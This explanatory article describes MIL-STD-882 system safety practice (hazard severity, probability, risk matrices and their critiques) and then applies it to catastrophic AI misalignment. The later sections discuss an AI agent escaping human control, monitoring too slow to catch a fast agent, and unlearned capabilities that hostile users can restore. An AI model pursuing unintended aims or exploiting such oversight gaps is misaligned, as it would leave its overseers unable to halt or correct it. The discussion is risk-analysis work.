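# Hazard severity and risk acceptance in system safety engineering, and how they apply to catastrophic AI misalignment

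## What is system safety, and what is MIL-STD-882 for?

System safety is a branch of engineering that aims to prevent accidents. Engineers look for ways a system could cause harm while they are still designing it, remove those dangers where they can, and reduce the rest until a named official agrees to accept the remaining risk. The discipline took shape in American missile and aircraft programs in the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known standard is MIL-STD-882, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 1969 and has revised five times since. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a car-industry safety standard for military work, describes MIL-STD-882 as a requirement for various systems across all branches of the armed forces.

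### Why engineers stopped waiting for accidents

For decades aircraft designers learned mostly from crashes. They built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew again. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* calls this method by its usual name, fly-fix-fly, and notes that it worked best with low, slow aircraft. The method was good at preventing repeat accidents, but losses were heavy. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 lives between 1952 and 1966.

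The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on pilots, but some engineers thought that too simple. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes a 1946 paper in which William Stieglitz argued that manufacturers must design safety into an aircraft, as they do performance and structural strength, and that they needed a specialist group to do it.

The argument won out when the Air Force began to build intercontinental missiles, which exploded often and had no pilots who could be blamed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of the missiles becoming operational. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fueled missile to the surface and had not considered that a crew might need to lower it again. The first time a crew tried, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet,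 and then the missile fell. Each designer on these projects had been responsible for the safety of his own part, so problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed. Leveson writes that repairing all the deficiencies would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole weapon system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Fly-fix-fly was also unsuitable for nuclear weapons because nobody could tolerate the first accident.

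Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, distinguishes system safety from reliability engineering, the older practice of making each component less likely to fail. A system can cause an accident even when every component works. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost because of how the sensors in its landing legs interacted with the software that shut down its descent engines, although both worked as specified. System safety engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to anything that could cause it, including design errors and poor management. They also start early because, according to Leveson, 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the first stages of a project.

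It is hard to show that system safety works, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with roughly similar missions. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe had such a program. The agency warns that newer technology and different contractors probably explain part of the gap. The F-14 still needed 66 safety modifications between 1973 and 1982, which cost at least $110 million.

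Individual cases are better evidence. A safety engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Two other types of aircraft used the same system, and the services quickly barred all of them from certain low-level missions until engineers fixed it.

### The basic terms

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out definitions that everyone working under the standard must use. An elevator can illustrate them. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, such as a car full of people hanging from cables above a deep shaft. The accident is called a *mishap*, which is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. In this example, the mishap is the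 car falling. *Severity* is the magnitude of the possible consequences. The fall belongs in the top severity category, Catastrophic, for which a single possible death is enough. *Probability* is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and *risk* is the combination of severity and probability.

Elevators have brakes that engage when the cable loses tension. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 presentation by McAllister and Turner from the Air Force and the contractor Raytheon, lists these brakes as an engineered safety feature, along with the ground-fault interrupters that cut off household current. The brakes make a fall much less likely, but the hazard remains because the car still hangs over the shaft. An architect could eliminate the hazard only by designing the building without an elevator, for instance by putting everything on one floor.

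The Department of Defense defines a risk as *acceptable* if the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further mitigation. The definition includes no numerical threshold or test of reasonableness. The rank of that authority depends on severity and probability combined, so a deadly hazard does not automatically go to the most senior official. The decision also covers only hazards that someone has identified. The Air Force Safety Agency made this explicit in 2000 when it defined residual risk, the risk passed on to the user, as acceptable risk plus unidentified risk. The Department dropped the term "residual risk" from the 2012 edition of the standard, although most other fields still use it.

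The definition of system safety has moved in the same direction. In the Air Force handbook of 2000, the purpose was to "optimize all aspects of safety" within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. By the 2012 standard, it had become to achieve acceptable risk within much the same limits.

### How the standard developed

The Air Force published the first system safety specification in 1962, for ballistic missiles only, and Minuteman became the first weapon system with a formal safety program written into its contract. NASA built a similar program after the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) and the Air Force handbook give similar accounts of the editions up to 2000.

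| Date | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 | First specification, for ballistic missiles |
| 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | Extension to aircraft, space and electronic systems |
| July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | Extension to all the services and the full life cycle |
| June 1977 | Revision A | Probability levels and risk acceptance |
| March 1984 | Revision B | Separate tasks; first detailed treatment of software |
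| January 1993 | Revision C | Joint analysis of hardware and software |
| February 2000 | Revision D | Removal of the task descriptions |
| May 2012 | Revision E | Return of the tasks; new software methods |
| September 2023 | Revision E, Change 1 | Requirements on civilian harm |

According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the 1963 specification included an unqualified rule that catastrophic hazards will be eliminated. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) added grades of probability to the existing grades of severity and made risk acceptance a criterion for safety programs. A program could now keep a hazard capable of killing people if the mishap was unlikely enough and the right official agreed. The old rule could hardly have worked for a missile full of propellant, where the hazard is nearly inseparable from the machine's purpose. Still, an estimate of likelihood could now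 determine what a program did about its worst hazards. The revised standard continued to describe identifying hazards early, and eliminating or controlling them, as the main contribution of system safety.

Revision D came out of a broader campaign against military standards. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry turned the Pentagon toward commercial standards. Leveson writes that this abolished MIL-STD-882 along with other military standards, though according to the Air Force handbook program managers could keep using revision C, generally with a waiver. The Department kept the standard on condition that it specify what contractors must achieve and let them choose the method. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) therefore moved the task descriptions, ready-made pieces of safety work that a program can order in a contract, to a separate reference work. Leveson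 called the result "watered-down", as did McAllister and Turner, who added "We overdid it" when reporting on drafts of its replacement.

A first draft of the replacement existed by mid-2004, and McAllister and Turner hoped to publish in late 2005. In October 2008, Smith expected it to be finished by the middle of 2009. The Department finally issued revision E on May 11, 2012. It restored the tasks and added new ones, including an analysis of hazards that arise when several systems work together. The tasks are still optional, so a contract that cites the standard without naming any tasks binds the contractor only to the definitions and general requirements.

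Change 1, of September 27, 2023, was a small amendment intended mainly to make safety reviews of future weapons consider features such as a way to abort after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that a Pentagon plan for protecting civilians called for the change.

A joint working group has been considering whether to keep the standard, because federal policy favors civilian standards where they are adequate. The group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that candidate in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. The group then turned to the faults of revision E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical members had identified 62 gaps by October 2024, and that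 a revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

Revision F had not appeared by September 1, 2026. On that date, the edition history on GlobalSpec's catalog page for the standard, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), still ended with Change 1.

### The process in outline

The current process has eight elements, which Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, sets beside the eight steps of revision D and finds fundamentally unchanged. A program must:

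1. document its approach to system safety;
2. identify and document hazards;
3. assess and document the risk of each;
4. identify and document possible mitigation measures;
5. reduce the risk;
6. verify, validate and document the reduction;
7. have the appropriate authority accept the risk, and document the acceptance;
8. manage risk for the rest of the system's life.

Engineers may repeat parts of this sequence several times. A program must obtain acceptance of a known hazard's risk before exposing people, equipment or the environment to it. If the program discovers a new hazard after the system enters service, or learns that a known one is worse than previously thought, it must seek formal acceptance of the new or revised risk. A hazard tracking system, in effect a permanent log open to both the contractor and the government, records each hazard, the measures against it and the acceptance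 decisions.

### Why apply this to misaligned AI?

*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Catastrophic misalignment* is misalignment that leads to mass harm, which at the extreme means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. "Catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning here and implies far more harm than MIL-STD-882's category Catastrophic, for which a single death is enough.

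The standard's vocabulary fits AI misalignment reasonably well. An unintended aim that a system has acquired in training is a hazard even if the system has never acted on it, because it is a condition that could lead to harm. The harm itself would be the mishap. One difficulty is that a mishap involves *unintentional* death or damage, and a misaligned system might do harm deliberately in pursuit of a goal. The natural reading is that "unintentional" refers to the intentions of the people who build and operate the system, so harm that none of them intended still counts.

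Developers of advanced AI are in a similar position to the designers of the first missiles, who had a new technology, little operating experience, and the possibility of accidents too severe to learn from by trial and error. Misalignment also differs from a component failure. Leveson observes that in most software-related accidents the software operates exactly as intended, so making it more reliable does little for safety. A misaligned AI system might likewise be very good at what it does, and engineers looking for component failures would find nothing wrong with it.

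Some researchers have begun to try these methods. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed an imaginary but typical AI company that lets an AI agent write code for its internal systems. They defined "loss of control" as a state in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Misalignment can cause this, but Carlucci and colleagues argue that gaps in supervision can too, and that tests of the AI model alone would miss those gaps. For example, a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to react may be too slow for an agent that works much faster, even if the monitoring is otherwise sound.

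Their results support the hazard-finding half of system safety, though they caution that different analysts would probably have listed different hazards. They did not attempt the other half, in which someone rates a risk and accepts it. They found no basis for estimating probabilities, since no catastrophic loss of control has yet occurred. They also drew the boundary of the analysis around the company and treated loss of life, or of human control over the planet, as losses to society, which is outside that boundary.

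## How does the standard rank a hazard?

Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882 judge how bad the mishap from each hazard could be and how likely it is. They then use a table, the risk assessment matrix, to convert those two ratings into one of four risk levels. The level determines which official may accept the risk.

### Severity categories

The Department of Defense's 2012 text sets these criteria:

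| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
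| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workday | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A mishap falls into a severity category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, so an accident that hurts nobody but destroys a $12 million radar is Catastrophic. When analysts estimate the financial loss, they count equipment, cleanup, injuries, environmental liabilities and any fines they can foresee. According to Gill, the Department raised the dollar thresholds in 2012 to match the size of modern programs.

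A single death is enough to put a hazard in the scale's highest category. A hazard that could kill one mechanic therefore gets the same category as one that could kill everyone aboard a transport aircraft, and human extinction would get that category too. A commentary from the publisher Wolters Kluwer objects to the same feature in an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which puts one or two deaths in the same category as mass casualties.

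### Probability levels

The standard describes each probability level in words, once for a single item and once for a fleet. An optional appendix adds example numbers.

| Level | Single item, over its life | Fleet | Example band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
| B. Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
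| C. Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in a million |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

Level F is only for hazards that are no longer present. No amount of training, warning or protective equipment can earn it.

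The Probable and Occasional bands each cover a factor of ten, while Remote covers a factor of a thousand and Improbable has no lower limit. The numbers also match the verbal definitions poorly if they refer to an item's whole life. A mishap with a 5 percent chance of happening during that life falls in the Probable band, even though Probable is defined as happening several times. The numbers and definitions agree only if the numbers refer to a much shorter exposure, such as one flight hour.

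The numbers are not binding. Gill explains that the 2012 edition moved them out of the main text, leaving only a remark there that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A program must document any numerical definitions it uses. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a mishap occurs, but calls it "necessary and appropriate" to rely on the verbal descriptions where no such data exist.

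### The matrix

| Severity | A. Frequent | B. Probable | C. Occasional | D. Remote | E. Improbable | F. Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2. Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3. Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4. Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

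Each cell's code combines the severity number and the probability letter, so 3D means Marginal severity and Remote probability. Revision D also numbered the cells from 1 to 20, but the Department dropped that numbering in 2012.

Only Negligible hazards can be ranked Low. A Catastrophic hazard stays at Medium or above unless it is eliminated, and it drops to Medium when analysts judge it Improbable. It then has the same risk level as an occasional accident that makes someone miss a day of work. *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions* (Rodriguez, 2012) lists the program manager as the official who accepts both Medium and Low risks, so the manager can accept the risk of a deadly hazard that analysts have rated Improbable.

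Programs may alter the definitions or the matrix with formal approval. The U.S. Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, labels the standard's Serious risks as Medium in its own matrix, and a group or division commander or director approves them. So a reader who sees "Medium" in a safety report needs to know which matrix the analysts used.

### A worked example

For example, an army truck might have a fuel line that runs just above the exhaust, with a fitting that vibration can loosen. The hazard is fuel under pressure close to a hot surface, and the mishap is a fire that kills someone in the cab. The figures below are invented probabilities of a fatal fire during one truck's service life.

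| Stage | Chance per truck | Cell | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 5 in 1,000 | 1C | High |
| Engineers move the line away from the exhaust | 2 in 10,000 | 1D | Serious |
| They add an automatic fire extinguisher | 2 in a million | 1D | Serious |
| They add a valve that cuts off fuel when pressure drops | 5 in 10 million | 1E | Medium |

The first rating is the *initial risk*, which stays on file as a fixed baseline. The last is the *target risk*, the level the program manager plans to reach. Rodriguez also describes *event risk*, which applies to a particular configuration during a particular event. If soldiers test-drove the truck after the first change but before the others, the event risk would be Serious, and someone would have to accept it before the test.

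Severity stays at Catastrophic throughout because someone could still die if the extinguisher and the valve both failed. An electric truck would eliminate this hazard, but the program would then have to rate the hazards of its battery.

The extinguisher makes a fatal fire a hundred times less likely but does not change the hazard's rating. The valve reduces the remaining risk only fourfold, but it lowers the rating by one level because the estimate happens to cross a boundary.

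The example also assumes that analysts should rate the fatal fire, although most leaks would only stain the ground or scorch the engine. Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer, describes a long-standing convention of rating the worst credible outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for its own projects, notes that choosing which outcome to rate can be difficult. Its example is a fire, which can do no harm or kill several people.

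### Units of exposure and split hazards

A probability means little without a unit of exposure. The Department of Defense lets programs choose the unit, with options including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. This choice can change a hazard's rating. Suppose each truck runs for 10,000 hours in its life and the army buys 10,000 trucks.

| Unit of exposure | Original truck | Truck with all three changes |
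|---|---|---|
| One hour of operation | 5 in 10 million: Medium | 5 in 100 billion: Medium |
| One truck's life | 5 in 1,000: High | 5 in 10 million: Medium |
| The whole fleet's life | About 50 fatal fires: High | 5 in 1,000: High |

If the program measures the probability of a fire per hour, the original truck is Medium, and the program manager could accept a design that would cause about 50 fatal fires. If it measures the probability across the fleet, even the improved truck is High, although the army would most likely never have a fatal fire. The verbal definitions do not settle which measure to use. A 1-in-200 chance of a single fire across the fleet sounds like "unlikely to occur, but possible", which is Improbable, but the example bands make it Occasional. The appendix adds only that programs should define the size of the fleet.

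Analysts can also lower a rating by splitting a hazard into several. Before the engineers added the valve, the truck's fire risk was 2 in a million, which is Serious. The program could have skipped the valve and logged three hazards instead: a loose fitting, a cracked hose and a leaking pump seal. If each accounted for a third of the risk, each would have a chance of about 7 in 10 million and be rated Medium. The truck would be just as dangerous, but the program manager could accept the risk without going to a more senior official.

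The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". Clemens gives the example of a vehicle that could lose a front wheel at highway speed and crash, killing the occupants. An analyst who finds that risk too high can instead examine the threads on one of the wheel's mounting studs. If those threads fail, the other studs take the load and nobody dies, so the entry looks harmless. Clemens calls this an "artful deceit". It is hard to spot because the more detailed analysis looks more thorough.

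A system's total risk can grow large without any deceit, because the risks of separate hazards roughly add together but officials accept them one at a time. If a system has 200 Catastrophic hazards, each with a probability of 9 in 10 million, each is ranked Medium. Their combined probability is about 18 in 100,000, which would be ranked Serious if it were entered as a single hazard. Clemens warns that analysts and managers may wrongly conclude that the whole system is acceptable because each hazard is.

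Counting the entries does not solve the problem, because a long list may only mean that the analyst was careful. Clemens suggests spending money wherever it removes the most risk per dollar, even if that means working on lower-rated hazards first.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Many other fields use risk matrices, partly because standards such as MIL-STD-882C encouraged them. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that little research had tested whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically how they can go wrong.

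A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, a fault called *range compression*. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, which is called reversal. Three invented hazards illustrate both faults in the current military matrix. Expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Cell | Risk level | Expected loss |
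|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2C | Serious | $1,000 |
| Y | $9 million | 9 in 10,000 | 2D | Medium | $8,100 |
| Z | $1 million | 1 in a million | 2D | Medium | $1 |

Y and Z are in the same cell, although one is 8,100 times worse than the other. X ranks above Y, although Y would cost nine times as much and is almost as likely. The UK Ministry of Defence says that risk typically varies by a factor of 100 within one cell when each band covers a factor of ten. In cell 2D of the American matrix, it varies by a factor of 10,000 because the Remote band is so wide.

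*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of reversal that Cox and colleagues built on MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably count as Frequent, but the first is Negligible and is rated Medium, while the second is at least Marginal and is rated High. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Ten pounds of fuel in one pool may do more damage than the same amount in small drips, so the example is not decisive. The comparison of X and Y does not have this weakness.

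Cox shows that a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when their severity falls as their probability rises. This pattern is common, since minor accidents tend to happen more often than disasters. Suppose that severity and probability each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and that a simple matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard is Low if both values are under 0.5 and Medium if one is over. Every Low hazard then has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk, the product of the two, is at least 0.125. Every Medium hazard has one value over 0.5 and the other under 0.25, so its risk is less than 0.125. Every Medium hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every Low one.

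Real hazards rarely fit this pattern, so the example shows a possible result rather than a typical one. In the abstract, which the risk management writer Julian Talbot quotes, Cox also estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent.

Krisper would abandon matrices. Their categories are *ordinal*, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are, so adding or multiplying them makes no sense. Krisper would have analysts estimate a plausible range for each quantity, simulate many outcomes, and plot how likely the losses are to exceed any given amount. Managers could then compare that curve with the losses they are willing to bear.

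### Leveson's objection to the probability ratings

Leveson (2019) argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that the main problem is the estimates, which better arithmetic would not fix. In most modern systems, she writes, nobody can predict the likelihood of an accident with any accuracy. Past accident rates describe older designs, and organizations usually build a new system because the old ones no longer suit them. Even if the design stays the same, people come to use it differently and its surroundings change.

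When analysts have no data, they rely on judgment, and Leveson uses the work of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to explain why that judgment is poor. People tend to treat an event as unlikely if they cannot easily imagine how it could happen. They also tend to stop looking after finding one possible cause, and if that cause seems far-fetched, they rate the event as improbable.

Leveson's main example is an official safety assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. It rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable because of duplicate hardware and careful software development. Duplicate hardware protects against parts that wear out, but not against a design error that both copies share. The assessment also rated a loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, although a loss of communication had contributed to a 1994 accident in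 which American F-15 fighters shot at Black Hawks. It mostly analyzed failures one at a time, so it could miss the effect of losing several instruments together in poor visibility. It also assumed that the crew would respond correctly.

Leveson's team examined the same helicopter with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe control actions and the circumstances that could produce them. They found realistic and fairly likely ways for every supposedly improbable failure to happen. The team also studied the positioning system of a new naval vessel, but the operators relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine in what sounded like one of the scenarios the team had identified.

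Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from people who developed the rival method. It shows that an "improbable" rating can reflect what analysts left out, but not how often official ratings are wrong. Such omissions matter a good deal because the rating can move a deadly hazard from Serious to Medium.

Leveson would keep the matrix but replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The best score would go to causes that designers can eliminate, followed by those they can reduce through design, those they can only detect and respond to, and finally those that depend on training and procedures. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, develops this idea into a replacement for the MIL-STD-882E matrix. The approach assumes that stronger controls make accidents less likely. Leveson acknowledges this but considers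 it safer than trusting old failure rates or making up probabilities "out of thin air". The concern about made-up probabilities also applies to Krisper's simulations, which need numerical inputs.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders mostly accept that matrices are crude but argue that they are still useful. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift" to show which problems to study in detail. Later, it helps send each risk to the right level of management, so that senior people see only the most important ones. Both specialists and non-specialists can follow it, and it shows injuries, pollution and financial losses together. Julian Talbot (2018) adds that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating.

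Talbot also thinks people misread Cox as condemning risk matrices outright. Cox concluded that they "should be used with caution", with careful explanations of the judgments behind them.

This defense works well when the matrix is used to sort hazards for investigation, because the investigation can correct the order of X and Y if it is wrong. The defense is weaker when the rating decides who must sign to accept the risk, as it does under MIL-STD-882E, because a small change in an uncertain estimate can then take the decision away from a senior official. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may choose estimates, consciously or not, that attract less scrutiny from management. It suggests drawing error bars on the matrix to show how uncertain each estimate is, and says that a matrix should never be the only technique for examining complex or high-consequence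 issues.

The idea has nevertheless spread to AI. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. They strongly recommended risk matrices for comparing and prioritizing risks, but cautioned that all ten techniques together would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. One version they describe replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake, so no probability is needed.

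## What must be tried before a risk may be accepted?

Before asking an official to accept a risk, a program must look for ways to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of measure from most to least effective in its *design order of precedence*. Engineers start at the top and move down when a measure is not feasible or is not enough. According to Hales, the Pentagon working group that looked for a civilian replacement required any candidate to include ten elements, one of which was such an order.

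### The five steps

One example is an older type of radar transmitter whose vacuum tube needs thousands of volts. The hazard is the high voltage inside the cabinet, and the mishap is the death of a technician who opens the cabinet and touches a live part. Designers could act at any of the five steps.

| Step | Radar example | What has to go right later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through design selection | Choose a transmitter that uses transistors running on about 50 volts | Nothing |
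| 2. Reduce the risk through design alteration | Move the adjustment knobs outside the cabinet, so that technicians seldom open it | Technicians must avoid live parts on the few occasions when they do open it |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | Fit a door switch that cuts the power | The switch must work |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Fit a light that glows while the circuit holds a charge | The light must work, and the technician must notice it and stop |
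| 5. Rely on signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Label the door, teach technicians to discharge the circuit, and issue insulated gloves | Every technician must follow the rules every time |

The examples follow advice in the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the third revision of the standard. The Department told designers to substitute less hazardous materials and to place equipment so that maintenance exposes people to high voltage as little as possible. It also told them to consider interlocks, which, like the door switch, keep a machine safe without anyone having to act.

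The last column gives the reason for the order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains why ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, uses a similar order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Protection inherent to the product is likely to last, but even a well-designed guard can fail or someone can get around it, and users may not follow instructions.

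The order ranks measures by how dependable they usually are, and a lower step sometimes removes more risk than a higher one. For the army truck in the previous section, moving the fuel line made a fatal fire 25 times less likely, while the extinguisher made it 100 times less likely. But moving the fuel line is more dependable, because the line stays in its safe place and an extinguisher can lose pressure over the years. Because safety devices can deteriorate like this, the 1993 edition called for periodic checks of them where applicable.

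That edition had only four steps. The top one, "design for minimum risk", covered both eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk through design. The Department split these into two steps in the 2012 edition, so engineers must now decide whether a design measure removes a hazard or only makes it less dangerous.

### Two rules about warnings and procedures

The Department reserves the Eliminated rating, which Gill lists among the 2012 additions, for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot justify this rating because they leave the hazard in place. For example, gloves and signs may make electrocution from an electrical cabinet very unlikely, but the cabinet still contains thousands of volts.

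The measures the Department names all depend on people, but its requirement that the hazard be gone also rules out safety devices. A cabinet with an excellent door switch still has high voltage inside, and so does one with its knobs moved outside. Only the transistor design meets the requirement, and even then the program would have to treat the mains supply as a separate hazard.

The Department of Defense also advises programs that relying only on signage, procedures, training and protective equipment "should be avoided" for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. The Department was stricter in 1993, when a contractor needed a specific waiver to use written warnings as the only protection against a hazard in the top two categories. That year's edition also stated that such hazards "shall not rely solely on warnings, cautions or procedures/training". A contractor that found this impossible or impractical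 had to recommend alternatives.

In standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A program today can therefore rely on training alone to control a deadly hazard and still comply, if the right official accepts the risk. The current advice also applies only when a program uses nothing above the fifth step, so a program that added a warning light to its signs and gloves would satisfy it, although the 1993 wording arguably excluded that combination too.

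### Cost, schedule and performance

The Department's stated goal is always to eliminate a hazard if possible. If that isn't possible, a program should reduce the risk "to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". For example, if the transistor transmitter would arrive two years late or have half the range, the program may reject it and keep the tube.

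The Department sets no test for whether a further risk reduction is feasible, such as a sum that a program must be willing to spend to save a life. The official who accepts the risk therefore largely decides when to stop looking for improvements. The Air Force Materiel Command's *System Safety Group Information* (2023), a guide for the panels that advise program managers on safety, lists accepting the risk without further action as a possible solution, alongside redesign and safety devices.

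The firm requirements mostly concern documentation. A program must identify possible measures, estimate how much each would reduce the risk, and record them in the hazard tracking system along with the measures it selects. It must also check that the selected measures are in place and work. If the radar later kills a technician, investigators should be able to tell whether the program knew of a low-voltage design and rejected it.

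Engineers can start at the top of the list without estimating probabilities. The 1993 edition says that severity alone will generally be enough early in a design, because the priority then is to eliminate hazards. Engineers need probabilities later, to rank the hazards that remain. This helps with hazards like loss of control, for which Carlucci and colleagues could not estimate probabilities.

### Where AI measures fit

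Ziosi and colleagues reviewed unsolved problems in managing the risks of *frontier AI*, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They sort protective measures by where each one acts: the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem of customers, governments and other outside parties. They intend the order to reflect how effective the measures are likely to be. Because they follow Guide 51 rather than the military standard, the steps in the third column below are an interpretation.

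| Measure | Level in Ziosi and colleagues | Step in MIL-STD-882E | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building a given system | Not on their list | 1 | A system that does not exist cannot cause a mishap |
| Limiting capability or autonomy | Varies | 2 | The system can do less harm or has fewer chances to do it |
| Filtering training data | Data | 2 | The model may never learn certain dangerous things |
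| Training for intended aims | Model | 1 or 2 (disputed) | The training changes the model itself |
| Safeguards around the model | System | 3 | A separate mechanism blocks harmful actions |
| Monitoring | System | 4 | An alarm helps only if a response follows in time |
| Usage policies | Closest to ecosystem | 5 | People have to read the rules and obey them |

**Not building a system.** Ziosi and colleagues begin their list of mitigations with training data, so they assume that someone is building the system. They treat halting a release, or recalling a model from the market, as a decision made after evaluating the model's risks. By then the model exists, and they note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. Cancelling a release would therefore leave some of the hazard in place.

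Design selection can eliminate a hazard without ending the project. A company that wants to predict the shapes of proteins could train a model only for that task, instead of a general agent that can also write software and use the internet. This is like replacing the radar's tube with transistors.

**Limiting capability or autonomy.** Suppose an AI agent can suggest changes to a company's software but cannot make them. If the designers never connected it to the live system, the limit is a design alteration. If they connected it and a separate program checks each request, the limit is an engineered feature, and the check has to work every time. Two companies could both report that their agents "cannot" change the software while one relies on a design alteration and the other on an engineered feature.

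**Filtering training data.** Developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for biological attacks, before a model learns from it. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to inherently safe design because it acts early, but they call it "deceptively difficult". Filtering is expensive, and filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. Internet text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

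The evidence is mixed. Ziosi and colleagues cite B. W. Lee and colleagues (2025) and K. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) as emerging evidence that models may be able to robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. They cite K. Li and colleagues (2025) and Maini and colleagues (2025) for the finding that this does not extend to simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

This matters for misalignment because an unintended aim seems more like a tendency than a body of knowledge. Filtering might take away some of a misaligned system's means of doing harm, which would lower the severity or probability of a mishap. It is less likely to remove the aim, particularly if the aim comes from a later stage of training. A capable system might also find the missing knowledge elsewhere, such as on the internet.

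**Changing a trained model.** Developers usually shape a model's behavior by training it further on examples or on feedback from people and other AI systems. They can also try *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove a harmful capability. Ziosi and colleagues report that current unlearning methods suppress such capabilities in most situations, but that hostile users can easily restore them with prompts or more training. Although unlearning resembles design alteration because it changes the model itself, it can be as fragile as a removable guard. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile measures may give companies unjustified confidence when they decide whether to release a model.

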